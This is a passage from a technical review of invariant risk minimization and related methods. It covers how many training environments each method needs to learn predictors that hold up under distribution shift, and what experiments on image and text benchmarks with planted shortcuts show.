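Overlap in the invariant features is necessary in the threshold model but not enough for IRM. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the invariant feature is 0 or 1 and equals the label, while the environmental feature matches it with a probability that varies between environments. Consider the rule that predicts 1 when

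x_inv + 0.9·x_env > 0.95.

The rule makes no errors on any combination of zeros and ones, so it satisfies the constraint under the argument's zero-one loss, which counts errors. This remains true with infinitely many environments. But if x_env is −1, the rule misclassifies examples with x_inv = 1.

Both ERM and IRM are guaranteed to succeed in this model if every combination of invariant and environmental values in a future environment occurs in training. If the environmental features take new values, both fail. The conference version of Ahuja and colleagues' paper requires overlap only in each group of features separately, but a later version requires joint overlap. The stronger condition is necessary. If the training data contain only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), each feature takes both values, but a rule that follows the environmental feature makes no training errors and fails on (1, 0).

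### What the information bottleneck adds

Ahuja and colleagues added an *information bottleneck* to remove the dependence on environmental values. Among predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint and have low training risk, it selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much the output varies. Suppose the environmental feature in the example matches the invariant one 90% of the time. Passing on both features takes 1.47 bits, while the invariant feature alone takes 1 bit and is enough for perfect accuracy. In practice, the method penalizes the variance of the output instead, which is easier to compute.

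They proved that this selects the invariant solution in the threshold model when the environmental features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent continuous noise. In that case, relying on the environmental features adds noise without adding information about the label. The proof allows future environmental features to take any value, but it still requires support overlap for the invariant features.

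The bottleneck can't replace IRM's constraint when the environmental features carry extra information about the label, as colour does in the original Colored MNIST. When tuned on the test environment, ERM reached 16.8% test accuracy, ERM with the bottleneck 50.2%, IRM 67.0% and IRM with the bottleneck 67.7%. When tuned only on the training environments, none of the four reached 20%.

In a ten-digit version, by contrast, the labels depend only on the digit. ERM and IRM reached 60.3% and 61.5% accuracy, and both rose to 71.8% with the bottleneck. Every combination of digit and colour occurs in training, and a network trained without the colour cue reached 99%. Despite this overlap, the trained networks didn't find the best predictor, which the data could in principle identify.

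### How much data IRM needs

Environments and examples are separate requirements. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared the number of examples that the two methods need. They first considered *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but the average label for a given input does not. If the environments also share the same range of inputs, ERM and IRM have the same ideal solution. Their bounds on the number of examples are:

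ERM: (8L²/ν²)·log(2H/δ)

IRM: the larger of (8L²/ν²)·log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2/δ)

H is the number of candidate predictors, ν the permitted excess risk, δ the probability of failure and ε the permitted size of the penalty. L and L′ are upper limits on the loss and on its derivative with respect to the scalar classifier. With a million candidates, L = L′ = 1, ν = ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are about 14,000 examples for ERM and 14,600 for IRM. IRM has no advantage here, but it requires little extra data.

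ERM and IRM differ when the label causes some of the features, or when a hidden variable affects both. ERM then remains biased even with unlimited data. For linear models, IRM comes within a distance √ε of the invariant weights with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as many examples.

This result assumes a stronger form of linear general position at rank one, which requires at least twice as many environments as input dimensions. If the label is a polynomial of degree p in the invariant features, the required number grows as the p-th power of the input dimension. A quadratic with 100 input dimensions would need on the order of 10,000 environments. The number is large but finite because a polynomial can't behave independently in every region. The result also assumes that the inputs are a linear mixture of the hidden features, and non-linear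 mixing remained an open problem.

Experiments on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 examples, showed the same division. ERM and IRM performed similarly under covariate shift, and IRM did better in the other three versions. When a hidden variable linked colour to the label, IRM had an error of 45% and ERM 70%, but IRM was still only slightly better than guessing, which has an error of 50%.

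### Directions, regions and feature values

"Coverage" therefore refers to different requirements in different results:

| Setting | What the training environments must cover |
|---|---|
| Exact IRM with linear predictors | Every direction in which the environmental features' relation to the label may vary |
| Penalized IRM with an unrestricted featurizer | Nearly every region where future examples may lie |
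| Exact IRM with analytic environments and continuous inputs | A small but completely filled range of settings |
| Any method, in linear classification with threshold labels | All future values of the invariant features |
| ERM or IRM in the same threshold model with fully informative invariant features | All future combinations of invariant and environmental values |

Training environments can meet one requirement without meeting another. Two random halves of a dataset contain the same feature values but don't differ from each other in any direction. Environments in a small region can vary in every direction, which is enough for a linear regression but barely constrains what an unrestricted featurizer does on distant examples.

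## Methods and assumptions that reduce the number needed

The threshold of d_e + 1 environments applies to IRM's objective in one data model. Other methods find the optimal invariant predictor with fewer environments, in some cases two, because they compare more statistics between environments or restrict how a featurizer may combine the inputs. But each needs a stronger assumption about what changes between environments and what stays the same.

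### Removing the directions in which class means move

In the linear Gaussian model, write the input as x = Az_c + Bz_e, where A and B are fixed matrices. The positive examples in environment e then have the mean

Aμ_c + Bμ_e.

The first term is the same everywhere, so any difference between two environments' class means must come from the environmental features. Wang and colleagues built an algorithm on this, which they call ISR-Mean (ISR stands for invariant-feature subspace recovery):

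1. Average the positive examples in each environment.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the d_e directions in which these averages vary most.
3. Project the inputs onto the directions perpendicular to those, which removes z_e.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the result with ERM.

E environments supply at most E − 1 independent differences, so ISR-Mean needs d_e + 1 environments whose means are not redundant. This is no fewer than the linear threshold, but none of ISR-Mean's steps can get stuck in a poor local solution, and it works whatever the environmental variances are. In the earlier example, where unequal variances led exact IRM to use the single environmental feature, ISR-Mean would detect that the class mean changes across environments, discard z_e and keep z_c.

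With too few environments, the method fails much as IRM does. When the environmental means are (3, 1) and (1, 3), the class means differ between environments only along (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves z_c and the sum of the two environmental features, and ERM then gives the weights 2, 4 and 4, the same bad predictor as IRM's. The published algorithm always removes d_e directions, so here it would choose the second direction arbitrarily and might remove z_c. The user also has to supply d_e.

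With k classes, an environment can supply more than one direction because each class has its own mean. ISR-Multiclass pools the directions of movement it finds within each class, so it needs only ⌈d_e/k⌉ + 1 environments (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). For 20 environmental features and five classes, it needs 20/5 + 1 = 5 environments, compared with 21 for ISR-Mean. The four environments after the first supply the 4 × 5 = 20 directions required.

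This reduction disappears if a new environment shifts all the classes in the same direction, as a brighter camera might. The five classes then provide only one direction per environment, and the number of environments needed returns to 21.

The published assumption is also slightly too weak. It requires the class means to span the environmental space, but the algorithm relies on changes in those means. Suppose there are two classes, two environmental features and two environments. One class's mean stays at (1, 0) while the other's moves from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The means span both dimensions, but the first feature's mean doesn't change in either class, so the algorithm can't identify that feature as environmental.

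Synthetic tests support the predicted number of environments when the classes do move separately. With five environmental features, ISR-Multiclass reached the best possible error with about three environments for three classes, and with two for more than five classes. Wang and colleagues also applied it to the hidden features of networks trained on ten-digit Colored MNIST. Average accuracy rose from 58.2% to 78.5% for ERM and from 73.9% to 82.0% for IRM, but ERM's accuracy on the worst combination of digit and colour rose only from 0% to 22%.

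### What covariance matrices add

The mean of 20 features contains 20 numbers, while their covariance matrix contains 210. A single pair of environments can therefore reveal every environmental direction at once. ISR-Cov subtracts the covariance matrix of the positive examples in one environment from that in another, which leaves

(σ₁² − σ₂²)·BBᵀ,

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the two environmental variances. The invariant part cancels. The directions that this matrix maps to zero are perpendicular to everything z_e contributes, and ISR-Cov keeps only those. Two environments are enough for any d_e, provided that their environmental variances differ. The means don't have to differ at all.

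ISR-Cov relies on variances that differ between environments, the same differences that complicate exact IRM. It cannot work if the variances are equal, and if they are close, sampling noise hides the difference. With 5,000 positive examples per environment, the standard error of an estimated variance near 1 is 0.02, so variances of 1 and 1.02 can't be reliably distinguished. Combining the results from several pairs of environments makes the method more robust. In synthetic tests with five environmental features and standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.3, ISR-Cov matched the optimal invariant predictor once it had at least two environments.

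The assumption that one number sets the variance of every environmental feature is harder to defend. If two environments differ in the variance of only 12 of 20 independent features, the matrix has rank 12, and the other eight features appear invariant.

Wang and colleagues also tried both methods on features from networks trained on real data, where the linear model holds only roughly at best. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, they treated each background as an environment. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 62.9% for ERM, 76.1% after ISR-Mean and 82.5% after ISR-Cov. DRO over these combinations reached 90.8% without either ISR method. All four combinations occur in training, although one has only 56 examples, so the test measures how well a method handles rare combinations rather than how well it extrapolates to new environments.

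### Matching features in rounds

Chen and colleagues assumed that, in each environment, the covariance matrix of the environmental features is an arbitrary matrix plus GGᵀ, where the entries of G are independent standard Gaussian draws, new for each environment. Every environment therefore varies at random in every direction.

The iterative feature matching algorithm divides the training environments into small groups and uses one group per round. In each round, it looks for the largest set of perpendicular directions such that, within each class, the features projected onto them have the same second moments (the averages of their squares and products) in every environment of the group. It discards the other directions and repeats with the next group until the number of remaining dimensions equals the number of invariant features, which the user has to know. ERM then trains the classifier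 on the remaining features.

Counting equations shows why so few environments can be enough. If k environmental directions remain after a round, choosing them out of d_e leaves k(d_e − k) numbers free, and each environment after the first imposes k(k + 1)/2 equations. With 1,000 environmental features and three environments, k = 500 gives 250,000 free numbers and 250,500 equations, so a match is unlikely and at most 499 directions should remain. Three fresh environments reduce these to at most 249. By this rough count, none are left after nine rounds, so 27 environments are enough instead of 1,001.

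This result depends on matching the environments in rounds. If the algorithm matched all 27 together, about 70 environmental directions could survive by the same count, because the algorithm could tailor its choice to all 27 environments. When it works in rounds, it fixes its earlier choices before the new environments arrive.

Chen and colleagues proved that the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of d_e, and they describe the total number of environments as growing that way too. But the number of environments per round also contains a logarithm, so their proof gives a total closer to the logarithm squared, with unspecified constants, which is still far below d_e.

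ERM and IRM do not benefit from the random covariances. IRM can still fail with up to d_e environments, as described earlier, and ERM has a similar problem. Suppose the mean of the invariant features has length 1, and the variances are 1 before the random part is added. Then any linear classifier with at least 97.7% accuracy in every training environment is wrong at least half the time when the environmental means reverse. The training data contain the information needed to rule out such a classifier, but neither objective uses it.

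Under the same assumption, even a logarithmic number of environments is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues show in an appendix that subtracting the covariance matrices of two environments is enough, but they call this shortcut extremely brittle and too closely tied to the data model. It can also give a different result from matching. For example, two independent environmental features might have the same means in both environments, but variances of 2 and 1 in the first and 1 and 2 in the second. Their sum has variance 3 in both environments, so matching keeps it. Subtraction gives +1 for one feature and −1 for the other, so it discards both. Matching compares only the features it keeps, whereas subtraction also compares how they vary with the other features.

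Matching can be part of training a neural network. Chen and colleagues added a row of noise to MNIST images that was linked to the label in the 12 training environments but not in the test environments. A three-layer network reached 56.0% test accuracy with ERM and 56.1% with IRM. An existing method that matches feature means and covariances at the last layer reached 65.2%. Matching at every layer reached 75.5% with separate environments for each layer and 77.9% with all environments at all layers, so using separate environments, which the proof relies on, did not improve accuracy here. They chose the settings by test accuracy, which inflates all of these figures.

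Mean-shift, covariance and matching methods for classification assume that the invariant features have the same distribution *given the label*, whereas IRM requires the label to have the same average given the features. In the three-variable regression, a method that matched features given the label would discard the cause, X₁, and keep the effect, X₂. This is because the variance of X₁ given Y is σ²/2, which is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other, while the distribution of X₂ given Y is the same in both.

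### Choosing variables instead of mixtures

Restricting the featurizer can also reduce the number of environments needed. IRM's bad predictor in the linear example depends on a particular sum, z_e1 + z_e2, whose relation to the label happens to be stable. A featurizer that can only include or exclude whole variables can't isolate that sum. It has only 2ᵖ subsets of p variables to choose from, rather than infinitely many mixtures, and two environments are usually enough to rule out every bad subset.

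Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, developed this idea for linear regression. Their method, EILLS, minimizes

Σₑ average of (Y − β·X)² + γ·Σⱼ Σₑ [average of (Y − β·X)·Xⱼ]²

over the weights β, where the sum over j includes only variables with a non-zero weight. The penalty checks in every environment whether the prediction error is uncorrelated with each chosen variable separately. IRMv1 checks only whether it is uncorrelated with the prediction as a whole.

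A variable is spurious here if it is correlated, on average over the environments, with the noise in Y. The method identifies the correct weights if every set of variables that includes a spurious one has different best coefficients in at least two environments. This condition is close to the weakest possible for a method that uses only linear information.

The same principle solves the earlier classification example if the learner receives z_c, z_e1 and z_e2 as separate variables. With means (3, 1) and (1, 3), the best coefficient for each environmental feature differs between the two environments. Any set containing either feature is therefore unstable, which leaves only z_c, so two environments are enough, whereas IRM needs three.

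Fan and colleagues give a small regression in which the condition can fail. Y equals X₁ plus noise, each with variance 1/2, and X₂ equals s·Y plus noise with variance 1. Only s changes between the two environments. The condition holds if the two values of s differ and their product is not 1. The second requirement rules out pairs such as s = 2 and s = 1/2, for which the best coefficient on X₂ alone, s/(s² + 1), is 0.4 in both environments. The average training loss doesn't distinguish X₁ from X₂ in this case either. Predicting from X₁ gives a mean squared error of 0.5 in both environments, while predicting from X₂ gives 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other, which also averages 0.5.

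Environments that differ only slightly satisfy the condition but require a large γ and more data. In this regression, and away from the exceptional case, the γ required grows in proportion to

((s₁ + s₂)/(s₁ − s₂))².

This is 9 for values of 0.5 and 0.25, and 9,801 for 0.5 and 0.49. Fan and colleagues make the same point with cows and camels. Two datasets are easy to work with if the background matches the animal 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other, but not if the rates are 90% and 89%.

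### Non-linear functions of chosen variables

*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to neural networks in a version called FAIR-NN. One network predicts Y from the variables it selects. For each environment, a second network receives the same variables and is trained to detect any pattern in the first network's errors. When fully optimized, the second network measures the average squared gap between the prediction and the true average of Y given the selected variables in that environment.

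The identification condition is the non-linear counterpart of the EILLS condition. If adding a set of variables would bias the regression, the average of Y given that set must differ between two environments at values that occur in both. The condition therefore requires a form of support overlap, which the country watermark from the earlier example would violate.

This penalty would detect the ball construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues if the hidden features were the inputs. Their predictor uses the environmental features outside the balls, so it counts as having selected them. The second network then receives them everywhere, including inside the balls, where they predict the label almost perfectly. In the earlier example with 1,000 environmental features and labels coded as 0 and 1, the average squared gap is about 0.11, whereas the gradient penalty for the same predictor was at most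 2 × 10⁻²⁴. FAIR-NN would still struggle with that example, because the environments overlap too little and the plain ERM predictor leaves hardly any errors to find.

Gu and colleagues also worked out which variables the environments must change, assuming no hidden common causes. The environments must alter every effect of Y that isn't caused by another effect of Y. Suppose an illness causes a fever, and both the illness and the fever affect sleep. Environments that change how the illness produces fever will normally also change how sleep relates to the illness. One new environment can alter all the necessary variables at once, so two environments can be enough.

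If the training environments do not alter some of these effects, the method keeps them, along with their causes. The resulting predictor remains valid in any future environment that alters only variables already altered in training. Coverage therefore depends less on the number of training environments than on which variables they alter.

### The cost of searching

Choosing variables reduces the number of environments needed, but it can take a lot of computation. With 25 variables, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, subsets to search. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing methods, including EILLS, took over half an hour with 25 variables. EILLS and FAIR-NN can replace the search with a form of gradient descent that works well in experiments but isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

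The difficulty is partly inherent in the problem. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same non-zero best linear predictor in two environments, even when the exact covariances in both are known. No efficient algorithm can therefore solve the problem in general unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard when the identification condition holds, and more data can't help because the exact covariances are already known. Zhou and colleagues found a similar computational limit, assuming that a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard.

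These results describe the worst case, and additional structure can remove the barrier. The same 2025 paper proposes a relaxed method that adds a penalty to ordinary regression. The penalty on each variable's weight depends on how much predictions vary between environments when the model includes that variable. A setting controls how thoroughly the method measures this variation. A setting that takes little computation is enough if the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, while the one that takes the most computation works under the same conditions as EILLS.

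The method of Wang, Hu and colleagues, NegDRO, makes a stronger assumption and avoids the search altogether. It assumes a linear system in which environments differ only because each adds its own perturbations to the inputs. NegDRO minimizes the worst weighted combination of the training risks, but lets some weights be negative. With two environments and weights of 1 + α and −α, the objective is

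the larger risk + α·|R₁ − R₂|,

so a large α forces the two risks to be equal.

A short calculation shows how one such equation can determine any number of weights. Let v be a predictor's weights, v* the causal weights, and M₁ and M₂ the averages of XXᵀ in the two environments. If the perturbations are independent of the noise in Y, then

R₂ − R₁ = (v − v*)ᵀ(M₂ − M₁)(v − v*).

If the second environment adds variation in every direction, the right side is positive unless v = v*, so two environments are enough for any number of inputs. Wang, Hu and colleagues proved that, under their identification condition, gradient descent reaches the causal weights in time polynomial in the number of inputs. But NegDRO requires the causal rule to have the same risk in every environment. In the three-variable regression, the causal rule's risks are 10 and 20, so equalizing the risks would move NegDRO's solution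 away from that rule.

### Comparing the requirements

The counts in the table are for unlimited data. Researchers can use training data to check part of what each method requires, but they have to rely on knowledge of how the data arose for the rest.

| Method | Environments needed | With d_e = 20 | What training data can check | What has to be believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear IRM | d_e + 1, or d_e + 2 if variances differ | 21 or 22 | Whether one classifier is optimal in all training environments | The environmental features have varied in every direction |
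| ISR-Mean | d_e + 1 | 21 | How many directions the class means move in | The value of d_e, and fixed class means for the invariant features |
| ISR-Multiclass | ⌈d_e/k⌉ + 1 | 5 with five classes | Whether the classes move separately | The same as for ISR-Mean |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | 2 | Whether the covariances differ, and in how many directions | Every environmental variance changes and no invariant one does |
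| Iterative feature matching | Logarithmic in d_e, up to further logarithmic factors | Depends on unspecified constants | Whether the kept features match | Random variation in every environmental direction, and the number of invariant features |
| EILLS | 2 | 2 | Which sets of variables have stable coefficients | The inputs are the features themselves, and every set with a spurious variable is unstable |
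| FAIR-NN | 2 | 2 | Which sets give a stable average label, and where environments overlap | The same as for EILLS, in non-linear form |
| NegDRO | 2 | 2 | Whether the inputs vary more in every direction | Environments only add perturbations to the inputs and leave the noise in Y unchanged |

A check can occasionally expose a false assumption. In the regression with s = 2 and s = 1/2, X₁ and X₂ each have a stable coefficient alone but not together, which shows that the condition for EILLS has failed. If s were 2 in both environments, however, they would also be stable together, just as they would be if both caused Y.

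None of the guarantees covers photographs directly. The ISR methods and iterative feature matching assume that the inputs are a linear mixture of the hidden features, and EILLS, FAIR-NN and NegDRO assume that the relevant variables are already separate inputs. FAIR-NN allows the label to depend non-linearly on those variables, but it does not recover them from pixels. These methods offer no comparable guarantee from two environments when the mixing is unknown and non-linear, which is the setting in which Rosenfeld and colleagues argued that environments must cover the space.

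## What experiments show about number and diversity

An additional training environment helps IRM when it changes the label's relation to the environmental features in a new way, and otherwise does little. Experiments support this part of the theory well. They provide much less evidence on whether environments must cover a high-dimensional space, because most of them vary only one or two shortcuts researchers added.

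### Two environments or ten

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, rebuilt Colored MNIST so that they could adjust the environments. In one series of tests, they used two training environments and widened the gap between the rates at which colour disagreed with the label, keeping the rates symmetric around 20%. The link between colour and label in the pooled data therefore stayed the same. IRMv1 did better than ERM whenever the rates differed, and better than guessing in the reversed test environment once the rates were 5 percentage points apart. As the gap widened, its accuracy approached the 70.6% of a network trained on grey images.

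In another series, Choe and colleagues kept the rates between 10% and 30% and added environments within that range. Test accuracy was 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three, 68.3% with five and 68.4% with ten. Under the linear theory, the extra environments shouldn't help, because colour is a single environmental feature and two different rates already expose it. The researchers suspected that accuracy might even fall slightly, since more environments in a fixed range lie closer together on average.

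For IRM to work, the environmental feature must also vary more between environments than the supposedly invariant one. Choe and colleagues let the amount of label noise differ between environments, which made the digit's shape an unstable predictor too, while colour's rates of disagreement with the label stayed at 10% and 20%. IRMv1 still reached 70.4% accuracy when the noise rates were 5 points apart. Its accuracy fell to about 50% when they were 10 points apart, the same gap as for colour, and with larger gaps it relied increasingly on colour.

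Which environment is added also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) starts from three versions of Colored MNIST, in which colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Adding a fourth version with a 70% match left the baseline methods' accuracy in the 10% environment far from their median accuracy, while adding one with a 20% match instead brought the two much closer.

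But the 20% environment also makes colour a weaker shortcut in the pooled data. When the 10% environment is the test, and colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in the training environments, colour is right 80% of the time overall, more often than shape at 75%. Replacing the 70% environment with the 20% one lowers colour's rate to 63%, so even an ideal ERM classifier would predict from shape. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of a weaker shortcut.

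*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different invariance method. In its simulated regressions, adding a second environment with the same correlations as the first improved the results modestly at most. Adding a third with different correlations made the method recover the exact set of invariant variables more often. Regression on the pooled data improved little with the extra environments.

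### Several environmental features

The number of environments matters again when several environmental features vary independently. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) devised three small linear problems and a version of each with mixed inputs. The default setup had five invariant features, five environmental features and three environments. They tuned every method on the training environments alone, then shuffled the environmental features across the test examples so that they carried no information.

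IRMv1 came close to the best achievable result only in the regression problem, with or without mixing. In that problem, the environments differ in a single noise level, which changes all the environmental correlations at once. Three environments were still enough when Aubin and colleagues added more environmental features.

One of the classification problems resembles the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because every environment draws its own random mean for each environmental feature. With three environments, IRMv1's error was 48% to 49%, about the same as guessing. It approached the optimum at about six environments, one more than the number of environmental features (d_e + 1), which agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues' synthetic threshold test. With the number of environments fixed at three, adding environmental features made every method worse.

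The remaining problem simulates telling cows from camels, with animal features 100 times fainter than the background. IRMv1 had an error of 42% to 50% and ERM 40% to 47%, although a perfect linear rule exists. Aubin and colleagues attribute these errors to the very large weights this rule needs, which gradient descent has difficulty reaching. A shortage of environments is therefore only one possible reason for a poor score. *From Approximation to Emergence* also lists environment labels that fail to expose the mechanism, features that are invariant but uninformative, and poor optimization.

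### Separation and direction

Zhou and colleagues presented a measure of diversity at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They applied it to the regression model described earlier, in which each environmental feature is a multiple of the label plus noise and only the multiples change between environments. Their k is the number of invariant features, d_c, and their d − k is d_e.

Their *separation* γ measures how much the average of an environmental feature, given the invariant features, changes between environments. It is the root mean square, over the values of the invariant features, of the largest change in any environmental feature's average. In this regression model, γ is the largest change in any feature's multiple. If one multiple is 1 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, and the others change less, then γ = 0.6.

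When no multiple changes, γ is zero and the invariant features are unidentifiable. A large γ is not enough, however, because a single feature can produce it while all the others stay fixed. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use the *environment-difference matrix*

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments,

where μₑ lists the multiples in environment e. For any direction b of length 1, bᵀFb adds up the squared changes along b. The smallest eigenvalue of F is this total for the direction that varies least.

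If two environmental features have multiples (0, 0) in one environment and (1, 0) in another, γ is 1, but the smallest eigenvalue is zero because the second multiple never changes. Adding a third environment with multiples (0, 1) leaves γ at 1 and raises the smallest eigenvalue to 1. With E environments, F has rank at most E − 1, so the identification theorem, which requires full rank, applies only with at least d − k + 1 environments. Fewer environments can work without full rank when the variation has a simpler structure.

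Identification with unlimited data still leaves the question of how many examples are needed. If the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least a fixed multiple of γ², the critical number per environment is

n* = C·k(d − k)/(E·γ²),

where C depends on the noise and on how well conditioned the problem is. With fewer than n*/2 examples per environment, every method has a substantial error on some problem of this kind. With more than 2n*, some method's squared error shrinks in proportion to k(d − k)/(n·E·γ²), where n is the number of examples per environment.

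Reducing γ from 0.6 to 0.1 makes n* 36 times as large. The total number of examples is n* times E, and E cancels in that product, so once the environments vary in every direction, adding more with the same separation doesn't reduce the total amount of data required. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones. Their theorem still requires at least d_e + 1 environments, though, because F must have full rank.

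### A computational barrier with two environments

Informative environments don't guarantee that an efficient algorithm exists. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few inputs among many. They add one environmental feature whose multiplier differs between two environments. Exhaustive search can find the combination from a polynomial number of examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can if a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard. Zhou and colleagues motivate this assumption with well-known conjectures about finding hidden cliques in random graphs, but don't derive it from them.

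The hard part of these problems is finding the few useful inputs. That difficulty would remain if the environmental feature were absent or if there were more environments of the same kind. A simple comparison reveals the environmental feature, because its covariance with the label differs between the two environments.

Zhou and colleagues also ran small experiments inspired by this construction, where methods had to pick 4 invariant features out of 20. Exhaustive search reached a given accuracy with up to 27 times fewer examples than the best polynomial-time method. Exhaustive search is feasible here because there are only 4,845 possible sets, but the count grows rapidly with the number of features.

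### Gains that IRM shares with ERM

In the same kind of synthetic data, raising the separation γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen features from 0.20 to 1.0. At 0.1, the method identified invariant features no better than random choice, which would also average 0.20. Raising the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 increased the share from 0.70 to 1.0.

These experiments used only four environments for 16 environmental features. F therefore had a rank of at most 3, far below the 16 that the identification theorem requires. The methods could still succeed because they chose whole variables and didn't have to rule out every mixture of them. The experiments support the idea that separation matters, but they don't test the d − k + 1 count.

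The results on Colored MNIST are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues varied the difference between the environments' colour–label flip rates as a stand-in for γ. The table gives each method's accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst.

| Separation | Training examples | ERM | IRM | IRM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 54% | 61% | 7 points |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 69% | 76% | 7 points |
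| 0.8 | 2,000 | 76% | 84% | 8 points |

Between the lowest and highest separation, IRM gained 23 points and ERM gained 22. If IRM were improving mainly because it could detect that colour was unstable, its lead over ERM should have grown by more than this. IRM was also already ahead at zero separation, where there was no variation to detect. That part of its lead must come from something else, such as the penalty acting as an ordinary regularizer or a difference in tuning.

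ERM probably improves because colour becomes nearly useless in the pooled data, so relying on it barely improves training performance. If two flip rates are 0.8 apart, the lower is at most 20% and the higher at least 80%, so their average lies between 40% and 60%. That average is the pooled flip rate when the environments are the same size. Any future flip rate between 20% and 80% can also be produced by mixing the two training environments, so high separation requires less extrapolation. The symmetric design of Choe and colleagues avoids the change in the pooled data.

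In experiments on photographs, Zhou and colleagues changed the bias directly. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, and Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs. The shared bias is 0.9 in their "low-diversity" setting and 0.0 in their "high-diversity" setting. They describe this as an operational proxy that differs from the formal γ.

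On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 76% to 89% and IRM's from 82% to 90%, so IRM's lead shrank from 6 points to 1. On Waterbirds, ERM's rose from 68% to 84% and IRM's from 74% to 86%, so the lead shrank from 6 points to 2. This is expected when a shortcut is weakened, because every method improves and IRM has less to correct. IRM's own performance also depends on the strength of the bias, and Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that it can drop dramatically when the environmental features are strongly correlated with the label.

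### Planted shortcuts in text

Text experiments follow much the same design as Colored MNIST. Choe and colleagues ended film reviews with a full stop or an exclamation mark that usually matched the sentiment label. When they reversed this link, ERM was right 30.4% of the time and IRMv1 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained without the punctuation cue. However, they chose the settings partly by accuracy on the reversed reviews.

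Grunenwald and colleagues ran a broader test with two training environments and three kinds of shortcut:

- **Label-generated.** They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", throughout each text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- **Confounded.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
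- **Selected.** They left the texts unchanged but sampled them so that the label agreed with a trait such as length or star rating in 70% or 90% of cases.

In the test environment, the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed. A frozen DistilBERT language model turned each text into 768 numbers, and only the linear classifier on top was trained. The table gives test accuracy for ERM, then IRM.

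| Shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Confounded | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selected | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM scored higher in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data resembling the training set. Two environments were enough even though the classifier received 768 features, probably because changing the reliability of one shortcut simultaneously alters all the features that carry it, as changing the noise level did in the regression problem.

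Grunenwald and colleagues also widened the gap between environments while keeping the average strength of the label-generated and selected shortcuts at 85%. IRM often began to help when the gap was small and tended to improve as the gap grew. Because the average stayed fixed, this is better evidence that diversity matters than the comparisons in which the overall bias also weakened.

The results for confounding are less certain than they appear in the table. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by test accuracy, in a separate search over four values of λ and four levels of label noise. In that search, ERM beat IRM on the confounded shortcut for every dataset, noise level and λ. At the chosen λ of 100, it led by 2.3 to 5.4 points. The search averaged over different shortcut strengths, so it doesn't contradict the main results, but IRM's advantage under confounding evidently depends on the settings.

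IRM can also do worse than ERM when the invariant signal is strong. In the same search, without label noise, ERM scored 80.7% on news topics with label-generated words, and IRM scored 73.3% at the chosen λ. Choe and colleagues found a smaller difference on Colored MNIST without label noise, where ERM reached 92.7% and IRMv1 91.0%.

### Shortcuts that IRM only partly removed

Grunenwald and colleagues then compared ERM and IRM on real biographies, in which gender is linked to profession. They resampled the biographies so that a person had the more common gender for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the link in the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is below the 50%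 expected from guessing. For disc jockeys and paralegals, IRM's gain was 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 13.2.

The influence of actors' names was also difficult to remove. In some film reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's. Freeman's name was paired with positive reviews and Sandler's with negative ones every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. Inserting a misleading name lowered ERM's accuracy from 75.9% to 57.4%. With λ = 100, IRM's accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 67.1%, but it was less accurate than ERM on unaltered reviews.

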